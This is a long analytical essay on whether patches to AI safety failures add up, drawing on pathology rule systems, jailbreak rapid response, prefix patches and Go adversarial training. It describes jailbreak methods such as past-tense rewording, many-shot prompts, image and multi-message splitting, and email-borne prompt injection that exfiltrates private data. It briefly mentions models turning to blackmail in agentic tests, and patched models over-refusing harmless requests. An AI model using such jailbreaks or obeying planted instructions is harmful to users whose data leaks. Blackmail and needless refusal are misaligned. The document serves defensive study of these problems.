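Some developers expect that new failures will always appear and plan to keep fixing them. Fortune quotes OpenAI comparing prompt injection to scams and social engineering. Banks have never eliminated fraud, but they keep it low enough to stay in business. OpenAI calls its plan for keeping up with new attacks a rapid response loop. In May 2025 Anthropic set out a similar plan for its strictest safeguards: make jailbreaks harder, detect those that succeed, and keep improving the defences. Anthropic also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for new ones, and keeps several kinds of emergency response ready.

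This view accepts the critics' claim that another failure will always turn up. It holds that patching can be kept under control if each fix affects only the cases it was made for and the developer can check whether it has broken anything else. Ripple-down rules, the method that rescued the thyroid program GARVAN-ES1, came close to meeting both conditions, and laboratories have used the method since the early 1990s. It would help if models also learned general lessons from each correction, but the view doesn't depend on that.

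### Attaching a correction to the mistake

Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces the method to an observation about the specialists at the Garvan Institute. When someone asked them to explain a conclusion, they did not describe how they had reached it. They pointed to features of the case in front of them that justified it. The method therefore never asks an expert for general rules, only for corrections to particular cases:

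1. The program gives its conclusion on a case. If the expert agrees, nothing changes.
2. If the expert disagrees, they enter the right conclusion and select one or more features of the case that justify it.
3. The program attaches this correction, as an exception, to the rule that gave the wrong conclusion. It will try the exception only when that rule fires.
4. Before saving the exception, the program checks it against cornerstone cases, the stored cases that prompted earlier rules. If the exception would change the conclusion on one of them, the expert sees that case.
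5. The expert adds conditions until the exception leaves the old case alone, or decides that the old conclusion was wrong.
6. The program saves the exception and stores the new case as its cornerstone.

In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule. Experts can override a bad one only by adding an exception to it.

Suppose a laboratory's program comments on blood tests for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which rises when the thyroid gland is underactive. By default it makes no comment, and it has one rule:

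- Rule 1: if TSH is above 4, then comment "suggests an underactive thyroid".

The cornerstone case for Rule 1 is a hospital patient with a TSH of 60. Next comes a patient in the same hospital who is recovering from pneumonia and has a TSH of 9. Rule 1 fires, but the pathologist rejects the comment, because TSH can rise for a while as people recover from a severe illness. The pathologist selects "the patient is in hospital" as the reason for a different comment. The program then displays the first patient, who was in hospital too. A TSH of 60 is too high to blame on recovery, so the pathologist adds a second condition:

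- Rule 2, an exception to Rule 1: if the patient is in hospital and TSH is below 20, then comment "may be temporary; repeat the test after recovery".

Rule 2 would work very badly on its own, because most hospital patients have a TSH below 20 and nothing wrong with their thyroid, and all of them would get the comment. As an exception it does them no harm, since the program tries it only on patients whose TSH is above 4, and the pathologist did not have to think about the others.

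The tree limits where Rule 2 applies, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule is correct there. A third hospital patient might have a TSH of 15 because their thyroid really is failing. Rule 1 would have given that patient the right comment, but Rule 2 now overrides it. If nobody had to correct a report like this one before, the cornerstones include no such case, so the check misses the regression. A pathologist then has to notice the mistake and add an exception to Rule 2.

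The method can also make experts repeat the same correction. Laboratories often want several comments on one report, and in the version that allows this, more than one branch of the tree can produce the same wrong comment. Each branch then needs its own exception. Richards says that in practice experts seldom need more than two or three corrections to get a rule right, and that commercial versions copy a correction to the other branches automatically.

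### Thirty years of pathology reports

PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built its rule base of about 2,000 rules, only 200 of them before the system went live, according to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*. PEIRS commented on roughly 100 of the laboratory's approximately 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked each comment. The project ended because the hospital bought a new information system that could not exchange cases with PEIRS, not because of maintenance.

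Some of the people behind PEIRS then helped found a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sold a successor called Labwizard. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) gives the fullest figures on it. Over 29 months, experts at one laboratory added more than 16,000 rules while the system interpreted six million cases. Each rule took them 77 seconds on average, for a total of about 340 hours, or 12 hours a month. They edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports. Before switching methods, GARVAN-ES1's developers had added about two rules a day.

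In the same study, 4.8% of the reports from a rule base of 9,307 rules still needed edits, compared with fewer than 1% from another rule base for the same specialty that had only 1,036 rules. The smaller one gave less detailed advice, which probably explains most of the difference, because a detailed comment gives a pathologist more to disagree with. Even so, thousands of quick corrections kept the larger system usable without bringing its error rate down to the smaller one's, and it was still far from finished.

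The study's authors had interests in the vendor. Paul Compton, who devised the method, holds a small stake in the company. Later figures in *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* also come largely from the company. They cover more than 800 rule bases at over 90 sites, the largest with about 16,000 rules. One rule base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, and its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and ten hours or less in later years. Laboratories that tried the method and gave up would not appear in these numbers. Still, Richards notes that customers' rule bases kept growing after the company began to charge by use, and customers would have had little reason to pay for that if maintenance had become a burden. Richards also reports that the time needed to add a rule did not depend on how many rules already existed, unlike in XCON.

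Researchers outside the company have chosen the method for the same reason. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) applied it to interpreting questions in ordinary language, after hand-written grammar rules had proved hard to keep consistent in earlier projects. IBM researchers used it to clean up Indian street addresses and compared it with a commercial tool and two machine-learning methods. All four did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all over India. So a reason chosen by a person sometimes generalizes better than a pattern learned from data. Those learning methods date from 2010, however, and were far weaker than a modern language model.

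Pathology made the work easier because other rules don't usually depend on a comment in a report. Richards describes a nested version of the method, in which a conclusion from one tree can serve as a condition in another. Its designers found that changing a single concept could make the rest of the rule base inconsistent. XCON was more like this nested version, because every component it placed changed the situation for later rules. Ripple-down rules might therefore have helped DEC much less than they helped the laboratories.

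Pathologists also read the reports, at least at first, but they can reject only the conclusions they see. The company says over 80% of patient-specific reports now go out without a human check. Mistakes in those reports are caught only if someone notices them later.

The method did not cure brittleness either. Researchers added a warning for cases unlike any the program had processed, which appeared when a patient's results fell outside the range seen in earlier cases with the same conclusion. The warnings then needed their own rules, for example to stop the program from checking a male patient's ovulation data.

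### Fast responses to new jailbreaks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed something similar for language models. New defences had repeatedly failed within hours of release, so the team studied how much a developer could do after seeing a single successful attack, and stopped looking for a defence that would block every attack.

The researchers took six known jailbreak methods and gave the defender one example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers used these to train five kinds of defence for three chat models, including GPT-4o. The best defence was a safety classifier fine-tuned on the imitations and harmless requests. It cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attempts with the same six methods and by 93.6% on altered versions of those methods that it had not been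 trained on.

Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the team trained the classifier only on the original examples, repeated to fill out the dataset, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test. With 1,000 imitations per method, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time.

Another of the five defences was closer to an expert system. A language model wrote fixed text patterns, and the system blocked any request that matched one. With one example of each attack method, these patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. They were much less effective than the fine-tuned classifier against the altered versions. This is to be expected because the patterns describe the wording of an attack.

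The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues caution that this may be partly because they had trained it on harmless requests from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations they used to measure refusals. They also tested one round of patching against attackers who did not know about the defence. An attacker who did know might design an attack that exploits its weaknesses.

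Later systems repeat the cycle. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with a toll-road company that had switched from a menu-driven assistant with prepared answers to one built on a language model. An existing classifier caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe requests but only 12–50% of the same requests in three disguised forms. The team's own classifier, which is much smaller, flags any input that looks unlike its training data and then updates a small part of its weights. It typically reached its best defence against a new attack after two updates, though the slowest case took 38. Its performance on ordinary requests barely changed.

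*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a product in use. Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the team, sells a safety classifier that screens other companies' chatbot traffic. Once staff confirm that a new threat is getting through, AI agents write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, discard the bad ones, keep those the current classifier gets wrong along with some it gets right, and train a new version. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The same job used to take people 40 to 90 hours.

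Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system closed 14. It failed on an attack in a language for which the agents could not write good examples. Sangfor's staff had previously handled three or four threats a month, and at that rate about half would have joined a backlog. The new system kept up easily because each threat took no more than a day's work.

Two precautions keep these patches from interfering with one another. Each version starts from the original base model and trains on all the examples kept so far, so a failed round has no lasting effect on the weights. To be released, a new version must also score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, by a measure that counts both missed threats and wrongly blocked messages, and must not fall more than five points on any earlier threat. The score on the first threat was 96.7 after its own patch and 96.2 five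 patches later. Scores on six general safety tests stayed roughly at their original level.

Finding the failures is harder than fixing them. Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on six of the same threats, and it never adapted to two of them because the harmful messages looked like ordinary traffic and its detector did not flag them. Sangfor learned of such gaps in its system mainly from customers. Its designers had a person confirm each one, because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

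*GuardrailAgent* (2026) leaves out that step. When its check on requests misses a jailbreak but its check on answers catches it, the system stores the request as a candidate for a library it consults later. Storing the request is like adding a case to a ripple-down system, and it doesn't change the model's weights. But Ming and colleagues argue that stored attacks generalise weakly to new variants.

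### A patch in front of the model

Developers can also keep a fix separate from the model's weights, which stay unchanged. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train a short prefix, a block of numbers that the model processes before the user's text as if it were 50 extra words. They train it first to imitate a safer model's answers and then to prefer those answers to the original model's. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the prefix takes up 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model, and takes under two hours to train. A customer who dislikes the result can delete the prefix to restore the original model exactly.

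The table shows how prefixes against toxic language affected three models. The second column gives the share of provocative prompts that led to at least one toxic reply in several samples. Perplexity measures how badly a reference model predicts the text, and a rise usually means less fluent writing.

| Model | Prompts with a toxic reply | MMLU score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 92.5% → 18.3% | 45.7% → 45.1% | 8.8 → 10.8 |
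| Llama 3 (8B) | 85.8% → 23.3% | 66.0% → 65.9% | 8.2 → 13.9 |
| Aya 23 (8B) | 88.3% → 1.7% | 49.4% → 44.0% | 8.9 → 13.0 |

The two Llama models kept their general knowledge, while Aya, which had the largest safety gain, lost more than five points. In a separate test, three models answered about 70% of 320 harmful requests before prefixes were added and none afterward. Neither MMLU nor perplexity measures over-refusal, so these results don't show how many harmless requests the patched models would decline.

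Arif and colleagues then gave one Llama 2 model three patches in turn, against toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. The first patch reduced the share of prompts with a toxic reply from 100% to 43%. After they trained the same prefix on the other two problems, the share rose back to 85%. When they instead froze each prefix and added the next one beside it, the share rose to 93%. Averaging three separately trained prefixes did worst, with 99% of prompts drawing a toxic reply, and the model handled harmful requests slightly less safely than with no patch.

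The frozen prefix is the most telling of these failures. The toxicity patch nearly stopped working once other patches were added, even though nobody had changed it, like the power rule in the cabinet example. Keeping a patch in its own file makes it easy to remove but doesn't limit which answers it affects, because the model processes every prefix with every request.

### Knowing where a correction applies

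A developer who fine-tunes a model or retrains a classifier also has no reliable limit on which cases the change will affect. By contrast, an expert adding a ripple-down rule knows before saving it that it can affect only the cases on which its parent rule fires. If the parent rule fires on 1% of reports, even a disastrous new rule can spoil no more than 1% of them.

The developer's main safeguard is a regression suite, like the library of old cases that MYCIN's builders reran overnight. Sangfor's release test is one, and PatchBench's harmless neighbours could serve as another. Such a suite is good at catching widespread damage. If a patch spoils one in a hundred previously correct answers, a random sample of 1,000 old cases will almost certainly include some of them, but if it spoils one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none. Cornerstone cases can miss regressions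 too, but the tree confines any damage to cases under one rule.

A developer could try to copy the tree by switching a patch on only when a request meets a stated condition. That condition is hard to write. A fixed text pattern would give the same guarantee as a ripple-down rule, but an attacker could avoid it by rewording the request, as happened with the patterns in Peng and colleagues' experiment. A trained classifier could recognise reworded requests, but nobody could say in advance exactly which requests it would pick out.

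A chatbot also faces attackers who search for gaps in its safeguards, which a pathology system does not. A laboratory that edits 1.5% of its reports meets those errors only as often as unusual patients happen to arrive. If a chatbot's safeguards failed on 1.5% of an attacker's attempts, and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have about an even chance of success after 46 tries. A real attacker would do better by learning from each refusal, and could then reuse the successful method or pass it on. A low error rate on ordinary traffic therefore justifies much less confidence in a chatbot than in a pathology system.

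Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits misuse that takes many conversations over a long period, because the developer has time to notice the gap and close it. They say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm.

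## How far a patch reaches beyond the case that prompted it

Critics of patching expect a fix to stop one failure and leave its neighbours open. People who think patches add up expect the same fix to stop failures that nobody has found yet. Each side can cite experiments, partly because researchers test their patches in different ways. The tests fall into four groups, from easiest to hardest:

1. The same attack again: testers repeat the technique that prompted the patch, sometimes with new harmful requests.
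2. A variant: testers change the technique's form or use it in a new setting.
3. An unrelated known attack: testers use a technique that works on a different principle and played no part in making the patch.
4. An adaptive attack: testers search for a way past the patched system itself.

A good score on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good score on the next. A model can learn to resist a repeated attack by recognising its surface features, but a variant may lack some of those features and an unrelated attack may lack all of them. An adaptive attacker needs only one method that works. Suppose a patch stops 95 of an attack's 100 variants. A tester who picks variants at random gets through 5% of the time, but an attacker who can find out which five still work gets through every time.

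### Requests in the past tense

In 2024, many leading chatbots refused a harmful request but answered it when the user put it in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense. They made up to 20 attempts at each request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the past-tense ones. The rate rose from zero to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from zero to 27% for a small Llama 3 model. Two other judging methods gave lower rates for GPT-4o, both above 60%.

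The future tense worked less well, with 61% success against GPT-4o and 5% against Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two possible reasons. The models' safety training may have included more requests about future or hypothetical acts, or the models may treat questions about history as harmless, which most of them are.

They then patched the older GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed the refusals with ordinary conversations in different proportions. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

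| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that worked | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch worked on requests that were not in its training data, so the model had not simply memorised the examples. But the versions that stopped nearly every attack also refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought more training data would improve this trade-off. They tested only direct and past-tense requests, so the result doesn't show whether the patched model also resisted future-tense attacks.

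The first version of training on principles did not close this gap either. OpenAI had trained its o1-preview model to reason about written safety policies, yet past-tense requests succeeded against it 78% of the time, though many of its answers were vaguer and less useful to an attacker than GPT-4o's. A filter that OpenAI ran in front of its o1 models blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

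### Delaying an attack without ending it

Researchers can strengthen some attacks gradually and measure how a patch's protection fades. One such attack is many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a long prompt containing many examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that, on several tasks, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

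The improvement followed a simple formula:

*L* = *C* / *n*^*α* + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, and *L* measures how unlikely the model is to give a harmful answer (the average negative logarithm of the probability). The constant *C* sets how hard the attack is at the start, *α* sets how quickly extra examples help, and *K* is a floor that *L* approaches in very long prompts. An ideal patch would bring *α* close to zero, so that extra examples would barely help the attacker.

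Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model to respond harmlessly to attacks containing up to ten examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. After the patch, attacks needed more examples to succeed (a higher *C*), but the rate at which adding examples made them more effective (*α*) barely changed. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for good answers to similar prompts, had the same effect.

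If *α* is 0.5 and *K* is zero, an attacker can cancel the effect of a patch that doubles *C* by using four times as many examples. If a patch instead lowered *α* to 0.1, halving *L* would take 1,024 times as many. Requiring four times as many examples might be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts. But Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that the longest prompts models accepted grew about 250-fold between early 2023 and April 2024. It concludes that fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak". Attackers could also reduce the number of examples they need by combining the method with another jailbreak.

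This limit on fine-tuning need not be permanent. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on attack examples with suitable refusals substantially flattened the trend, so it did lower *α*. Two teams' similar patches therefore differed in how far they reached, and the details of the training probably matter more than either result alone suggests.

Anil and colleagues had more success with a patch that left the model's weights unchanged. Adding warnings before and after the user's prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test with 205 examples. Adding sample refusals cut it only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary use, and the attackers in this test did not try to get around the warnings.

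### The same request in another structure

Putting a request in the past tense changes its meaning slightly, so researchers can isolate the effect of form more cleanly by keeping the meaning fixed. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) considers pairs of inputs that mean the same thing but differ in form. One input might be a translation of the other, the same text spread over several messages, or a picture of the text. The paper defines a system as safe across a set of such pairs if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to its partner.

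None of the 2024 models tested met this standard. Average results could hide the problem. Text attacks succeeded at similar rates in a single message (21%) and over several messages (24%). But with Claude 3 Opus, 42% of the successful attacks worked only over several messages, and 8% only in a single one. A developer who fixed every failure found in single messages would have missed the 42% that needed several.

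The gaps were bigger when requests were put in images. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 3% of requests in plain text and 72% of the same requests in an image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted requests in a single image but gave harmful answers 25% of the time when the text was spread over several images. It also refused 69% of harmless requests in some of the unusual forms. Like the earlier Claude model that refused harmless role play, it seems to have learned to refuse requests because of their form.

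Broomfield and colleagues therefore tried a patch that removes the differences in form before judging the request. A model restates the request in plain English, and if it refuses the restatement, the system refuses the original too. This cut the success rate of the two image attacks that had worked best on GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, an existing safety tool, did about as well against the attacks but blocked 42% of the harmless requests.

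Having a model restate the request is a good way to extend a patch to variants, since the developer does not have to list them. It works only if that model understands the request at least as well as the model that would answer it. The attacks were chosen in advance, so nobody tried to mislead the restating step.

### Unrelated attacks

Protection against one family of attacks often gives none against another. The developers of R2D2, an open model, trained it against GCG, the computer-search attack. Past-tense requests still succeeded against it 98% of the time, the highest rate among the eight models in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's main test. But R2D2 was unusually weak to begin with, answering 23% of the direct requests.

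Their comparison of two OpenAI models is more informative. GCG attacks built on a different model succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of the time against the newer GPT-4o. Rated by the same judge, past-tense requests succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. GPT-4o was therefore almost immune to GCG, the older attack, but somewhat more vulnerable to the simpler past-tense requests. The jailbreak detector in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, by contrast, missed most GCG attacks.

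*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence that a patch can reach much further. Its method leaves a language model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken, depending on the prompt, the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words.

In one experiment, researchers trained a patch on only 15 plainly worded harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. They then tested five open models on nine types of harmful prompt, eight of which used jailbreak techniques absent from the training. The patched models rejected 96% of these prompts on average, compared with 71% before the patch. Refusals of harmless prompts containing alarming words rose only from about 9% to 10%.

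Fifteen examples are too few to teach a model what is harmful. The training paired each harmful request with a refusal based on how that model already refused, so the patch probably strengthened a response the model had but did not always use. This fits the finding by Wang's team that models often have more safety knowledge than their first answer suggests. The choice of examples made little difference, with 98% from training only on jailbreaks written by people and 97% from training only on GCG attacks.

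The attacks behind the 96% figure were not adaptive. Obidov and colleagues separately reran two of the methods, GCG and PAIR, directly against the patched models. In PAIR, one model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's answers. The table gives the average success rate over the five models after they were trained on plain harmful requests alone.

| | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 30% | 51% |
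| Patch, attacks not adapted to it | 4% | 6% |
| Patch, adaptive attacks | 11% | 18% |

When attackers could adapt, their success rate roughly tripled but stayed well below the rate against unpatched models. The defence was weaker than average on the DeepSeek model, where both adaptive methods succeeded about 28% of the time. Both are standard automated methods, and a skilled person who studied this particular defence might do better. The models tested had between 7 and 27 billion parameters and were far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, so the result may not hold for those systems.

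### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Researchers found an attacking program that lost to amateurs but beat KataGo, the strongest open program for the board game Go, in 97% of games. It did so by exploiting KataGo's misjudgement of large groups of stones that form a ring. Go should be an easy place to make patches work, because the rules are fixed, each player has a limited choice of moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any person.

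KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that a patched version never lost to the original attacker. After they retrained the attacker against the patched program, it won 92% of games using a slightly different ring. The retraining took 8% as much computing as the defence.

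A second attacker found an unrelated trick and won 91% of games when KataGo searched only briefly before each move. The developer then added positions from both new attackers, and Tseng and colleagues trained a third that won 56% of games even when KataGo searched very deeply. The first attacker had won 97%, so the patches had made the program harder to beat.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. Each new defender learned to beat the latest attacker in over 95% of games at a moderate search depth and could still beat earlier attackers, so the repairs accumulated, as supporters of patching would hope.

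But the final defender was still vulnerable to new attackers. One that was not part of the nine rounds won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. When the defender searched eight times as much before each move, this attacker's win rate fell to 4%. The last attacker from the nine rounds did better against deep search, winning 42% of games at the deepest setting.

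Nearly all the reliable attacks were versions of the ring trick, and the differences between them hardly matter to a human player. The program learned to counter these versions one at a time, although beginners can learn to counter the whole family. The final defender would have scored excellently on a test that used a fixed list of old attacks. The network's design did not cause this weakness, since a Go program built on a different kind of network lost 78% of games to an attacker using the same family of tricks.

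This is the strongest evidence for the critics, because adding more examples of a known weakness did not teach the program the general idea. A language model may not fail in the same way. KataGo learns only from games of Go, while a language model starts with broad knowledge that a correction can build on. The attackers in Tseng and colleagues' study could also play as many games as they needed against a program that never changed, whereas a company can patch its chatbot during an attack. Tseng and colleagues found each fixed attack easy to defend against and thought that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

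### Hidden instructions in Gemini's data

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar testing by Google on a commercial language model, using prompt injections hidden in material such as emails. In the main test, an invented conversation contained a private detail such as a passport number. The attack succeeded if the model used one of its tools to send that detail to the attacker.

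To patch Gemini 2.5, Google automatically generated thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses that ignored the attacks' hidden instructions and did what the user had asked. It trained the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning. The training included attacks through email but none through the calendar, so the calendar test measures how well the patch carried over to a new tool.

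Shi and colleagues then used three automated methods to search for new attacks on each model. Two of the methods produce attacks in ordinary language, and the third, Beam Search, adds random-looking text. The table shows the best success rate each method reached, first on Gemini 2.0 without this training and then on Gemini 2.5.

| Method | Email (in the training) | Calendar (not in the training) |
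|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The patch did not fully carry over to the calendar. Averaged across attack methods, the success rate fell by about 47 percentage points with both tools, but TAP worked almost as well on the calendar as it had before the patch, and an attacker would choose the method that works best.

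Gemini 2.5 did much better against attacks that Google had built for Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one, even though this test used five tools absent from the training. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 is.

The training may have helped more than it appears from these numbers. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. They think this partly explains why the ordinary-language attacks remained so effective. Because the models differ in both capability and the patch, comparing them can't separate the two effects.

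Shi and colleagues also tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, each against the same three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 pairings, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the one built for the unprotected model. In the other eight it did worse, possibly because the defended model's responses gave the search too little feedback. Attacks built for the unprotected model could still get through in those eight, so a failed adaptive attack is not proof of safety. In 2025, other researchers reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tried.

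One simple defence that held up well was a warning, placed after the untrusted material, telling the model not to reveal private information. It cut TAP's success rate on the calendar test to 10.8% with Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% with the specially trained Gemini 2.5, compared with 94.6% for the training alone. The warning works whatever form the attack takes because it forbids the outcome. But it could also stop users from sharing their own details with someone they trust, and Shi and colleagues doubted that it would suit every product. Google's released products also have safeguards that these tests left out.

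### From chatting to acting

Safety training for chat teaches a model which answers to withhold. That may not help when the model can use tools, because a usually harmless action, such as sending an email, can do harm even if nothing in the text looks forbidden. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that never breaks a content policy might still obey a planted instruction, since the instruction can look legitimate. In every setting they tried, at least one of their three attack methods succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 without special defences. Finding a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

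Anthropic's blackmail tests showed a related gap with no attacker involved. Models' good behaviour in chats had not carried over to situations where they could take actions. Training on well-reasoned ethical advice nearly closed the gap in those tests, so it is not inevitable.

Neither company's experiments show whether models released in 2026 still have this gap. Google tested Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Anthropic compared Claude models from 2025. *AttentionSwitch* appeared in November 2026 but tested only text answers from older models. Anthropic left the classifiers on when it tested Fable 5.1 on concrete tasks, so the results provide little evidence of how far the model's own training carries over. A direct test would switch off the classifiers and give a 2026 model the same harmful task twice, once as a question and once as a job to do with tools.

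### Which patches have passed which tests

Almost any competent patch stops a repeat of the attack that prompted it. Anthropic's June classifier, the past-tense fine-tuning and KataGo's extra training all did this. Patches often protect against variants of the attack too, but how well they do so varies. The classifier in *Rapid Response* and the system that restated requests in plain English gave strong protection against variants, while protection against many-shot prompts weakened as the prompts grew longer.

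Far fewer patches have stopped unrelated attacks. *AttentionSwitch* did so on small and mid-sized open models. R2D2's training against GCG and the detector in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* did not stop unrelated attacks.

No patch has stopped adaptive attacks completely. The best results come from *AttentionSwitch*, from Gemini 2.5 with the added warning, and from Fable 5.1's classifiers. None of the three patches changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning on examples of attacks has worked less well against adaptive attacks, both in Go and in Gemini. These results come from very different experiments, so they are not a controlled comparison.

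Critics and defenders of patching still disagree about whether reach adds up across many patches, and a single experiment could do much to settle it. Researchers would patch one capable model perhaps 50 times, fixing real failures in the order people found them, and save a copy after each patch. They would keep several families of attack secret from the people making the patches. Fresh attackers, both human and automated, would then get the same budget against every copy, in chat and with tools, and the researchers would also measure how often each copy refused harmless requests. Because every copy would come from the same model, differences in ability could not confuse the result as they did with Gemini. If the attackers' success rate kept falling from the first copy to the fiftieth while harmless requests still got answers, the patches would be adding up. If it fell only for the kinds of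 attack already patched, the critics would be right about reach.

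## Whether patches damage each other and ordinary use

Training a model to refuse one request makes it more likely to refuse others with similar features, harmful or not. A patch that stops attacks nobody has tried yet can therefore also block requests it was not meant to block.

Suppose a filter scores each request and refuses any request that scores 1 or more. It adds 0.1 if the request contains the word "kill", 0.1 if it asks how to do something, 0.4 if the target is a person and 0.2 if the target is an animal. A question about how to kill a neighbour scores 0.6, so it gets through. The developer trains the filter on that question, which adds 0.2 to the weight of each feature present. Then someone finds that a question about how to kill the neighbour's dog still gets through, and the developer patches that the same way.

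| Question | At first | After the first patch | After the second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a neighbour | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| How to kill the neighbour's dog | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The question about the program shares two features with each dangerous question, so each patch adds 0.4 to its score. Either patch alone would have left the score at 0.6, but the filter refuses the question after both patches. A developer who tested each patch separately on the original filter would have found nothing wrong.

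Training on the program question as a harmless example takes 0.2 off each of the two shared features. The filter then lets that question through and still blocks the two dangerous ones. But if the developer trains on a second harmless question of the same kind, the dangerous questions' scores drop to 0.8 and 0.6, and both get through again. Patches can therefore damage ordinary use and undo each other.

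### Damage close to the repair

PatchBench measures the first kind of damage in real models. To find failures worth repairing, Canesse and colleagues pooled 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets and kept 15,314 after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones. They put these to eight models, which gave 122,512 answers. A classifier flagged 6,380 of the answers as harmful help, and a language model ranked those by comparing pairs. The researchers then read the top 200 for each model and chose 50.

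The four repairs they tested all push a model's internal signals in a direction associated with refusing. They differ in when they push:

- AST pushes equally hard on every request.
- CAST pushes only when the internal signals resemble those for known harmful requests.
- AdaSteer varies the strength from request to request and adds a second push to offset mistaken refusals.
- AlphaSteer learns a push designed to vanish on harmless requests.

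The table shows results averaged over four small models. The harmless neighbours are requests that share wording or structure with a harmful one.

| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |

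CAST lowered scores on the general knowledge exam the least, and AlphaSteer lowered them far more. But CAST refused about twice as many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones as AlphaSteer did.

The methods also refused harmless neighbours for different reasons. On a Llama model, AlphaSteer mostly refused requests built like the harmful ones, even when they contained no alarming words. On a Gemma model, CAST mostly refused requests that reused alarming words. The best method changed with the model, but the trade-off between stopping harmful prompts and answering harmless ones remained. On Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model (109 billion parameters), AlphaSteer stopped the largest share of harmful prompts but answered only 75% of the neighbours, while AST answered 95% of the neighbours but stopped only 63% of the harmful prompts.

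These losses overstate the harm to a typical user, because Canesse and colleagues chose neighbours unusually close to dangerous requests, and most people seldom ask such questions. The losses matter more to people whose work involves them, such as toxicologists and security staff. The results also show the side effects of one broad patch rather than many small ones, because each repair was fitted to many of a model's failures at once.

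### Safety and helpfulness in newer models

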